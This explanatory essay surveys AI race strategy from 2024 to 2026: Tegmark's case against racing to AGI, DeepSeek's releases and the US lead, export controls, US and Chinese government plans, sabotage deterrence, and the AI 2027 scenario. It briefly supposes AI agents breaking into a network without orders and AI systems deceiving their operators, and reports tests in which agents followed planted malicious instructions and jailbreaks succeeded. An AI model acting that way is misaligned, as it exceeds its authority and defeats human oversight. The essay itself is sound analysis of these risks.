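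Both plans also need the leading country to remain a democracy. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would let whoever held it crush all opposition, and that anyone would find that power hard to resist. He put his hope in the American constitutional tradition. One of Tegmark's readers doubted that this would be enough if the president controlled the AI, because the country would then be a democracy only as long as the president wanted. A later critic in Current Affairs called Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic" and was alarmed that he was helping to give AI to the American military.

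### Tegmark's reply

Tegmark, whose MIT research group had worked on AI safety since 2017, thought the entente was against American interests regardless of one's view of China. He called the race to AGI a suicide race because, unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, both sides would lose everything if either one finished. His reason was that developers were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If that's true, it doesn't matter which country has better values, because neither country's values will determine what the AI does.

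He argued that most alignment work on language models trained them not to say harmful things but did little to shape any goals they might have. He compared this to training a Nazi never to reveal his views. The first AGI would probably combine a language model with memory, software tools and other systems, and research on controlling such combinations had barely begun. Companies spent far less on control than on making AI more capable, and some of their safety researchers were resigning in protest.

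He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling such an AGI. He didn't accept that companies were keeping good plans secret to stay ahead, because a company would much rather lose the race to a competitor that controls its AI than have that AI take over the world, so it should want every competitor to have the plan.

Tegmark also thought the race would make control less likely, because China was virtually certain to race if the United States pursued the entente, and both would cut corners. In his view, even someone who considered permanent dictatorship much more likely than extinction would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing way to control it. He thought the two countries could instead keep their nuclear deterrents and develop AI they knew how to control.

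Tegmark called this "tool AI" and thought it could provide almost everything people wanted from AGI, including new medicines and safer roads. Each country would set safety standards for its own companies, much as it does for drugs and aircraft. He noted that regulators keep the risk of a nuclear meltdown below 0.0001% a year, and he wanted AGI developers to give a similar numerical guarantee before proceeding. He thought countries could start without a treaty, because neither the American government nor the Chinese Communist Party would want a company to build something that might remove it from power. Once both had banned uncontrollable AGI at home, they could press other countries to do the same.

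### What a defender would have to show

To answer Tegmark, a supporter of the entente has to show that the leader will probably be able to control its AI before the lead runs out. Aschenbrenner had published a plan four months earlier, which offers reasons for hope but nothing close to the guarantee Tegmark wanted. He admitted that researchers didn't yet have good ways to measure alignment and might be unable to tell whether the AI systems helping them were honest.

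Several readers of *The Hopium Wars* thought that was the wrong standard. One proposed training AI on many examples of human values before it became capable enough to deceive its trainers. Tegmark replied that this plan contained no proofs or numerical limits on the risk. That reader thought formal proofs were unnecessary and probably impossible, but might support requiring developers to estimate that their AI had less than a 1% chance of ending the world. Another reader thought Aschenbrenner and Amodei might well be right that people could control AGI, but agreed that a plan that might work doesn't justify rushing ahead.

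One reader argued that racing could still make sense without much confidence that AGI could be controlled, if China was going to build it anyway. Suppose the United States values a controlled AGI of its own at 100, a controlled Chinese one at 20, a loss of control at 0, and a world where neither country builds AGI yet at 80. Suppose also that it wins if it races, and that both countries face the same risk of losing control. If that risk is 90%, racing is worth 10 to the United States, while holding back is worth 2 if China goes ahead and 80 if China also holds back. The United States should therefore hold back if it thinks the chance that China will do the same is more than about 10%. At a 50% risk, it should hold back only if that chance is above 57%. At a 20% risk, racing is as good as holding back even if China is certain to hold back too.

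The numbers are invented, but they show why Tegmark's argument is strongest when loss of control is very likely and China might stop. They also count against his claim that self-interest alone would stop both countries, because even at a 90% risk, the United States does better by racing if it knows China will race. Tegmark could answer that racing raises the risk or brings the disaster sooner, and the example leaves out both possibilities. But the two governments would still have to believe him about the danger, and one reader pointed out that this reopens the original argument about alignment. Either government could also enforce strict rules for consumer products while secretly building AGI for its military.

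Tegmark's alternative could become harder to enforce over time. One reader expected that within ten years, better algorithms would make dangerous AI possible in small data centres and then on home computers, even if large training runs stopped. Governments would eventually have to confiscate ordinary computers to prevent this. Tegmark was willing to wait a couple of decades for AGI, so on this forecast his plan would need a way to stop much smaller developers than those in the 2024 race.

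Supporters of a lead also have to say what the winner would do with it. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern asked what good it would do to reach AGI a year or two before China and then let China catch up. Aschenbrenner would use the time to impose a deal, and Amodei would use it to make his coalition too strong and attractive to refuse. Both plans would need AI that does what the coalition wants before China catches up.

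## DeepSeek's early 2025 releases and the size of the American lead

Aschenbrenner's plan assumed that the United States could be about two years ahead of China. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched a December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests, and let anyone download it. The release raised doubts about how long the American lead was and how much a leader could achieve by keeping its models private.

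### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek published V3, a general language model, in December 2024. R1 is V3 with further training that teaches it to work through a problem before answering, as OpenAI's o1-preview had done since September 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this training. The researchers had an early version of the model solve problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average of the 16. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, although nobody had shown it examples of good reasoning. The final R1 also learned from written examples, partly to make its reasoning easier to read.

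| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China, so it used OpenAI's published scores instead of running the tests itself. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* gives a less flattering comparison on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, where R1 didn't fully catch up with o1-preview despite coming out four months later. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

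### What the $5.6 million paid for

V3's low cost attracted almost as much attention as its performance. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which comes to $5.576 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That figure covers only chip time for the final training run, so it leaves out earlier research and experiments, salaries, and the cost of buying the chips. Turning V3 into R1 took another 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same price.

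In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published that January, Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, worth about $1 billion. At that price, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have cost about $41 million to buy. Amodei also denied that American companies had spent billions on comparable models. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars, and he thought it was still better than V3. In his view, DeepSeek had nearly matched American models seven to ten months older, for a good deal less money.

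He thought even the saving was roughly what people should have expected. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. V3 was also somewhat worse than the best American models, which he counted as another factor of two. A model like V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as an American model from a year earlier, or $5 million if the American model had cost $40 million.

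### Why a few months matter

Aschenbrenner wanted the leader to be able to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion. If the leader started seven to ten months ahead, it would still be one to four months ahead after the pause, but a rival only four months behind would overtake it two months before the pause ended. American companies might have had a longer lead than Amodei's comparison suggests, because they also had unreleased models.

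DeepSeek published R1's weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that people can remove a public model's safeguards by training it further. Britain's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, but permanently loses these options once the weights are public.

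Suppose an American company finds that its new model can help people make a biological weapon and decides not to release it. If a follower publishes an equally capable model six months later, the company's decision has delayed public access to the capability by six months. After that, keeping it from one rival government would no longer be enough, because anyone with enough computers could have it.

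### Amodei's case for export controls

Amodei thought DeepSeek's success made American export controls on AI chips more important. When training gets cheaper, he argued, developers put the savings into building smarter models, because those models are so valuable. DeepSeek's discoveries would therefore let both the United States and China get more out of every chip, and the number of chips would still matter.

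He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Several American companies would have that many chips. If China got them too, both countries would have such AI, making the world bipolar, and China might take the lead by devoting more talent and money to military uses. Otherwise only the United States and its allies would have it, and the world would be unipolar for a while. They might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI.

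This last step relies on the same feedback loop as Aschenbrenner's plan, but Amodei didn't propose using the lead to slow down, and his essay doesn't discuss alignment. As in his entente strategy, the lead was meant to keep authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance.

Amodei thought DeepSeek's chips showed that the export controls were working, because the company reportedly had a mixture of chips instead of a full set of the best ones. The United States had always banned H100 exports to China, so DeepSeek must have smuggled any H100s it had. The United States had allowed H800 exports until October 2023 and still allowed H20s, which Amodei wanted to ban. He thought a company could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but would struggle to hide a hundred billion dollars' worth.

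Amodei's figures can be used to estimate roughly how long a lead the controls could provide. If training costs fall fourfold a year, a developer with a quarter of the leader's computing power can match the leader's current model a year later. Amodei guessed that DeepSeek had a third to half as many chips as the major American companies. That implies a lag of about six to nine and a half months, close to the seven to ten months he observed. If American companies had a million chips each and DeepSeek still had 50,000, the lag would be about 26 months, slightly more than Aschenbrenner wanted. Adding another year would require another fourfold difference in chips.

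The calculation assumes that both sides find or copy the same improvements at about the same time. If automated research made costs fall fourfold every month and the methods leaked, a twentyfold advantage in chips would give a lead of only about two months. If the methods stayed secret, the lead could grow. Chip controls therefore work best with the tight security that Aschenbrenner wanted.

Maginative's *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek’s Advances “Expected”* notes a fear that export controls would backfire by encouraging China to make more of its own chips. Amodei thought Chinese chips wouldn't compete with American ones any time soon, but Aschenbrenner had been less confident. The controls can't restrict access to model weights that are already public, although they can limit how many copies a Chinese company or army can run.

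### The case for an agreement

A writer for the technology news site 404 Media would reluctantly pick an American "AI dystopia" over a Chinese one but objected that Amodei's two worlds weren't the only choices. Tegmark had described another in 2024, when he proposed that both countries ban AI they couldn't control and then press others to do the same.

A shorter lead makes that proposal more attractive, because a country that might lose a race has less to gain from racing. In the earlier example based on Tegmark's argument, the United States was certain to win if it raced. With a 50% risk of losing control, it did better to hold back only if it thought China was more than 57% likely to do the same. If the United States has only a 70% chance of winning, that threshold falls to 40%.

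But R1 also shows how hard it would be to enforce an agreement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the May 2025 version of R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. MIRI's draft agreement would ban any training above 10^24 operations, so it would have ruled R1 out. If training becomes four times more efficient each year, however, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit a year later. To keep such models banned, the members would have to lower the limit each year or stop the research that makes training more efficient.

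### DeepSeek's case for openness

DeepSeek wanted openness and faster progress. Guo and colleagues wrote that they were publishing smaller versions of R1 to give more people access to powerful AI, and that they hoped researchers would learn from these models and build more powerful ones. They also called it a huge milestone that a model anyone could use freely had matched closed ones.

OpenAI's founders had made a similar case in 2015, but they also argued that many equally capable AIs could restrain a bad one. DeepSeek's paper doesn't make that second argument. It rates R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as that of an OpenAI model from May 2024. It recommends that anyone who offers R1 to the public add a separate filter, as DeepSeek does.

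The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found much weaker safeguards in DeepSeek's models than in American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. In a simulated environment, agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. The announcement is partly political, and it quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declaring that "American AI dominates". But DeepSeek had also warned that jailbreaks worked on R1.

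Scott Alexander's objection to OpenAI applies here too, since a careless or malicious user can leave out the filter. How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Someone who thought R1 was far from capable of causing a catastrophe could reasonably support its release, but would need another argument for releasing a much stronger successor.

### What later tests found

NIST reported that the best American model in its 2025 tests beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks. It didn't estimate how many months behind DeepSeek was. In April 2026, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* estimated that this newer model was about eight months behind.

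Epoch calculates lags from an index that combines many benchmarks. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 the previous November, so Kimi was at least five months behind. The estimate is rough, because Epoch AI gives a plausible range of 148 to 159 for Kimi and 151 to 161 for Gemini. Other comparisons use different tests and periods:

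| Comparison | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones (Epoch AI) | Average since 2023 | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open models behind closed ones (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open models behind closed ones (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the frontier (NIST) | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Two Chinese open models on cyber tasks (AISI) | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |

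AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On short tasks that each test a particular hacking skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as an American model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than an American model that was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier of cyber capability even when it was released, so DeepSeek's lag on this test was longer than the headline range. AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

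These lags were shorter than the six to ten months AISI had measured through most of 2025. In January 2025, Amodei had expected the lags to grow. He thought several companies could match o1 only because the new kind of training was still cheap, and that fewer would soon be able to keep up as companies spent more on it. By mid-2026, the best Chinese open models were still less than a year behind.

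Some measures give the gap in performance rather than months. The Next Web (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. That doesn't show how long China would need to catch up, because a small difference in scores can take a long time to close when progress on a test is slow.

The gap between open and closed models is also different from the gap between China and the United States. OpenAI has published an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and the Chinese company Alibaba has kept Qwen3-Max closed. The gap between open and closed models would widen if every Chinese company stopped publishing its best models, and disappear if an American company published its best model, but neither change would make China's laboratories better or worse at building AI. Supporters of a democratic lead need to know how far behind China is, including any models it keeps secret,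 while people who worry about careless or malicious users need to know how far behind the best open model is.

### Learning from a rival's answers

A follower can save time through distillation, which means training its model on the answers of a better one. DeepSeek made its smaller versions of R1 this way, using about 800,000 examples. In January 2025 there were reports that it had also distilled Western models. Amodei took no position on the reports. In a later version of their paper, Guo and colleagues wrote that the data for V3's main training came only from ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek said it hadn't included those answers intentionally.

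The suspicion returned in 2026 with Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. But British and American government testers found it far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder, a news site, suggested that distillation might explain the difference. If American models refuse to help with hacking, a company that trains on their answers will have few hacking examples to learn from. Moonshot may instead have put less work into that skill, so the result doesn't show how it trained K3.

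How much time a leader has depends partly on whether followers rely on distillation. If a Chinese company learns mainly from American models, it will slow down when American companies stop releasing better ones, so those companies could pause for longer than the measured lag suggests. If it makes most of its progress independently, it will keep going and overtake them. The measured lag in months can be the same in both cases. To prevent distillation, a leader would also have to restrict who can use its best models, and would lose customers as a result.

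AISI suggests a more modest use for the lead, as preparation time in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model equally good at exploiting them. Four to seven months is a short time for alignment research, but it is long enough to repair a lot of software. Defenders would still have to work quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

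## Government strategies for an AI lead, 2024–2026

In "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Five months later, a commission that advises Congress proposed one. The Trump administration later made winning the AI race national policy, though it meant a different kind of race. Neither the commission nor the administration wanted a lead mainly to gain time for safety work.

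### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission sent Congress its *2024 Report to Congress*, which first recommended establishing and funding a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. Congress had created the Commission in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security.

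The Commission described AGI as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, which would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". This definition is more demanding than OpenAI's and closer to what Bostrom means by superintelligence. To reach AGI, the Commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Defense Department to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which gives a project's orders priority over almost all others.

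Both measures would speed up development. The recommendation includes nothing on safety research or when the programme should stop. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. The Commission wanted the United States to have the technology, whereas Altman's "Manhattan Project for AI" was meant to hold it for the whole world.

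Congress did not quickly take up the idea. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners about it the following February and found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, but little interest in regulating AI. A country can try to stay ahead in technology without trying to build superintelligence first, and Katzke and Futerman (2024) thought in *The Manhattan Trap* that most American politicians still wanted only a general lead in technology.

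### Vance in Paris

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not "AI safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities as making American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, keeping ideological bias out of AI, and making sure workers benefit. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as saying nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He thought those who built things such as power plants and chip factories would win it.

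Vance wanted to keep the lead he believed the United States already had in chip design, algorithms and applications. According to The American Bazaar, he also said that some authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and he promised to block such efforts. This concern was about people misusing AI rather than losing control of it.

*Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes Vance as adding that he didn't mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". But the United States did not join the more than 60 countries that signed a joint statement at the summit (Associated Press, 2025). Vance's priorities make sense if alignment needs little extra work, but if it needs another year, more power plants will only help developers reach dangerous systems sooner.

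### The race to have the largest ecosystem

The administration turned these priorities into policy on 23 July 2025 with *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025). The plan says the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The United States would therefore remove regulations, build more data centres and power plants, and sell its allies everything from chips to finished applications.

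The White House compared this competition to the space race, but a competition over standards and customers has no endpoint like the Moon landing, and a country can do well in it without being the first to build superintelligence. If dozens of countries already run their hospitals and armies on American chips and software, a Chinese model that scores slightly higher on a test won't immediately displace American technology. The plan therefore doesn't depend on a fast takeoff or on anyone gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

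This also explains why the plan supports open models. Aschenbrenner wanted the laboratories to guard their model weights, whereas the White House wanted the United States to have leading models that anyone could download, because they might become the standard for businesses and researchers around the world. It left each developer to decide whether to publish its models. Giving away a model can help a country that wants foreigners to depend on its technology, but it is among the most harmful things a developer could do to a country that wants to be able to pause for six months while its rival remains behind.

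The plan does include safety work. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces a passage in which the White House acknowledges that people don't understand the inner workings of frontier AI well and often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. The White House recommends a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on understanding AI systems, controlling them and making them harder to trick. Its stated reason is that unpredictable AI is difficult to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

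Much of that research would also help people who fear losing control of AI. But a system that behaves predictably in every exercise might satisfy a general without reassuring someone who thinks AI could deceive its operators.

The White House came closest to valuing the lead for safety in its section on testing, where it recommended that the government test frontier models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Because American models were ahead, it reasoned, the dangers found in them would probably be "a preview" of what foreign adversaries would soon have. Epoch AI later estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind on average, which would give officials about that long to prepare. This use of a lead doesn't require anyone to slow down, and the recommendations on testing don't cover what to do if a model is found to be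 dangerous.

The law firm Steptoe found that the phrase "AI safety" appears nowhere in the plan, and noted that the administration had already renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The firm still thought several sections dealt with safety under other names. The Institute for Law & AI welcomed the sections on testing and control, which it expected to be useful. The administration thus took some of the dangers seriously, but it saw them as problems to solve without slowing the race.

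### China's stated position

Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, China published its own plan, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). The plan calls AI an "international public good" and says countries can get its benefits safely only through global solidarity. It asks them to work mainly through the United Nations, share open-source technology, remove technology barriers and help poorer countries build data centres. According to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), the plan built on an initiative Xi Jinping announced in October 2023.

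The plan from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs included safety and "controllability" among its basic principles. It called for countries to assess the risks of AI, apply different rules to different levels of risk, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. It also called for more research into making AI safe and understandable, one of the few goals it shared with the White House. It did not mention a race or superintelligence.

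It encouraged bold experimentation and faster construction of computing infrastructure, and it didn't ask anyone to slow down either. China repeated many of these themes in a plan a year later. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes the plan as covering eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development.

A country that is behind has an interest in open technology and fewer trade barriers, including American export controls. These documents therefore don't show that China would pass up a chance to lead, nor do they show that it is trying to build superintelligence first. More than a year later, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) concluded in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China didn't yet appear determined to do so.

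If they are right, the Commission's programme could have started the race it was meant to win, which is the worry Hanson raised in 2008 about total war. Supporters of the programme could answer that China might change course quickly and hide it. The United States would then have to judge China by what it was building, because China's public statements would look the same whether or not it had changed course.

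### Why racing might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman argued that the assumptions behind the race to superintelligence make racing extremely dangerous. Those assumptions are that the first country to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. They took these assumptions as given and did not try to show that superintelligence would be powerful or hard to control.

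One danger is war. Superintelligence would give the United States a decisive advantage over China or Russia only if it could overcome their nuclear deterrents. Either country would therefore have good reason to attack an American project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. It might consider an attack less dangerous than letting the United States succeed.

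The United States could avoid an attack if its rivals didn't understand what was coming, but then it would have nobody to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but rivals could watch its electricity use, supply chains and researchers. Rivals could also hold off because they expected to win, but the race would then be very close, and the leader would have no time to spare for safety. Better security would stop spies from stealing the results and shrinking the lead, but it would also make an attack more tempting.

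Another danger is losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that a gradual takeoff is unlikely to give anyone a decisive advantage, because rivals would either keep up or see it coming and interfere. A country would have to improve its AI extremely quickly to gain one, which would leave its researchers very little time to develop new ways of controlling each system. In the earlier example, the leader got everything it wanted from a three-week takeoff, but only because one month of safety work beforehand was enough to keep the AI under control.

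Kokotajlo argued that a fairly short lead could be decisive even in a gradual takeoff, which suggests one weakness in this step. If he was right, a country might win without an abrupt jump and have more time for safety work along the way. But its rivals would also have more time to notice and attack, so a slower takeoff might reduce the risk of losing control somewhat while increasing the risk of war.

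The remaining danger is to democracy. Whoever controlled a superintelligence that could defeat foreign armies could also overpower everyone at home, and Katzke and Futerman thought a coup would become much more likely. A rushed, secret project would have little time for public debate or outside checks. The people running it might then end the democracy that Americans had raced to protect from China.

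### When a country should hold back

A government could accept all of this and still race if it thought losing would be worse. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, which it considers equally disastrous. The United States therefore builds, even though this puts all of humanity at risk. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it to 5% would reverse the decision.

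For this reason they call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it believes the other will, as in Grace's game with a 50% chance of disaster. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman's invented values for each outcome come out as follows for one country:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
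|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This country races | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%, so a government could be quite suspicious of its rival and still decide not to race.

The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to being the only country to race. If that value were 9, a country would hold back only if it thought its rival had at least an even chance of doing the same. If it were above 10, a country would always do better by racing, and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who expects alignment to be easy and doesn't think China would attack might well choose a number above 10. The paper is most persuasive to people who already think that winning the race would probably go wrong.

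Katzke and Futerman were optimistic about checking that a rival was holding back, because they expected a superintelligence project to look very different from commercial AI. This is one of their weaker assumptions, because the companies closest to the frontier sell their best models to the public and also use them for AI research, on chips that can do either job. A government could see a large data centre and still not know whether the AI inside was answering customers or helping to develop the next model.

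### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published "Superintelligence Strategy" in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expected China to respond to an American Manhattan Project for AI by attacking it, but they thought the threat of attack could keep the peace. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that made an aggressive bid for dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the effort, first by spying and quietly damaging training runs, and if necessary by bombing data centres. Countries would therefore have little reason to begin a bid they could not expect to complete.

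Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted the United States to keep competing in AI without bidding for superintelligence, and to make clear to rivals what would provoke an attack. They also recommended keeping advanced chips away from terrorists, making more chips in the United States, and building data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

The main reply is that sabotage is a much less reliable deterrent than nuclear retaliation. A government knows when nuclear weapons have hit its cities, but to stop a rival's bid for superintelligence it has to recognise the bid before it succeeds, decide that it has gone too far, and do enough damage. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and that existing measures of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. A government might think its rival was a month from superintelligence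 when the rival was five years away, or the reverse.

Sabotage works best as a deterrent when takeoff is slow enough to see but fast enough to alarm everyone. Suppose a government needs two months to detect a rival's intelligence explosion and another month to prepare an attack. If the explosion lasts a year, the government has time to stop it. If it lasts three weeks, the attack comes too late, so the government would have to strike in advance, against what might be an ordinary commercial project. If takeoff lasts ten years, no single month's improvement may look worth a war, even though the total is enormous.

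An attack might also only delay the country it targets. That country could keep copies of its model elsewhere and rebuild, with a new reason to hide its work and distrust its rival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could answer that deterrence doesn't require certainty, because even a moderate chance of losing a hundred billion dollars' worth of data centres might discourage a government. But the threat is least likely to deter a government that believes second place means permanent subjection, and such a government is also the most likely to start a Manhattan Project for AGI.

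### One Western project or several

A national bid could also mean merging the American companies, or those of several Western countries, into a single project. The Commission's recommendation didn't require this, since the government could have signed separate contracts with competing companies. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined such a merger in "Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?" (December 2024).

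Merging the companies would end the race between them, and one project might combine enough chips and researchers to get further ahead of China. But China might respond to an open bid for superiority by racing harder. Hadshar and Davidson thought the overall effect on the race was unclear. They were more confident that a single project would concentrate power. Several companies can compete for customers and expose each other's failures, and if one becomes too powerful, the government can turn to another. A single project would remove most of those checks. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that centralising would be a mistake.

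The race model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how merging AI companies could bring little benefit, even for someone who cares only about accidents. Suppose four American companies and one Chinese company are five teams that know each other's skill. With enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 45%. If the four American companies merge and nothing else changes, two teams remain and the chance falls to 23%. But if China sees the merger as an attempt at domination and enmity rises to 1, the chance is 42%, only three percentage points lower than before the merger.

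The model leaves out misuse, the danger that worried Hadshar and Davidson most. This example also assumes that the merged project is no more skilled than one of the companies was. If merging made it much more skilled, its longer lead would reduce the risk of an accident but make a seizure of power easier.

### September 2026

Trump still saw AI as a race that the United States was winning. In September 2026, after several companies had paused some of their work and called for a slower pace, he replied that a smart president was all the country needed to control AI. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States would stay ahead of China and everyone else.

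Trump was nevertheless willing to talk to China about the dangers of AI. After he met Xi, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and begin what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Reuters. China called it an AI dialogue. Trump also said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

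A channel for discussing incidents could make sabotage and retaliation less likely to start by mistake, without limiting what either country builds. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese network without orders, for example, Chinese officials could ask what had happened before treating it as an attack. The channel would be useful even if both countries continued to race, and it requires much less trust than an agreement to stop.

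On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it morally binding, but NDTV Profit reported that it was voluntary and had no legal force. Outside auditors might discover that a company's safeguards were poor, but they wouldn't give China any evidence that the United States was holding back, and the accord didn't require any of the companies to hold back.

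## AI 2027 and other 2025 plans that say how long a lead must be

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gave numbers for how many months ahead a country needed to be and how many of those months it should give up for safety. Neither the American nor the Chinese government had given either number. *AI 2027* is a detailed story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, wrote it with Scott Alexander and three other people. They meant it as a forecast, but it also shows what they thought a leader could do with a short lead.

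### How AI speeds up its own development

AI 2027 measures how much faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms with AI than without it. At a speed-up of three, the company makes three months of ordinary algorithmic progress in one month. The measure excludes gains from adding chips, which account for about half of AI progress and continue at the usual rate, so a tenfold speed-up in algorithms makes AI as a whole improve only about five times faster.

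| Date in the story | OpenBrain's AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps with coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the best research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is better than any human coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Copies of Agent-3 do most of the research | 10 |
| August 2027 | AI matches the best human researchers | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better than any human researcher | 50 |

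In March of the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times faster than a person. Research moves only four times faster than usual, because somebody has to choose good experiments and there aren't enough chips to run them all. In September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 make about a year of ordinary progress every week.

### A lead that shrinks and grows

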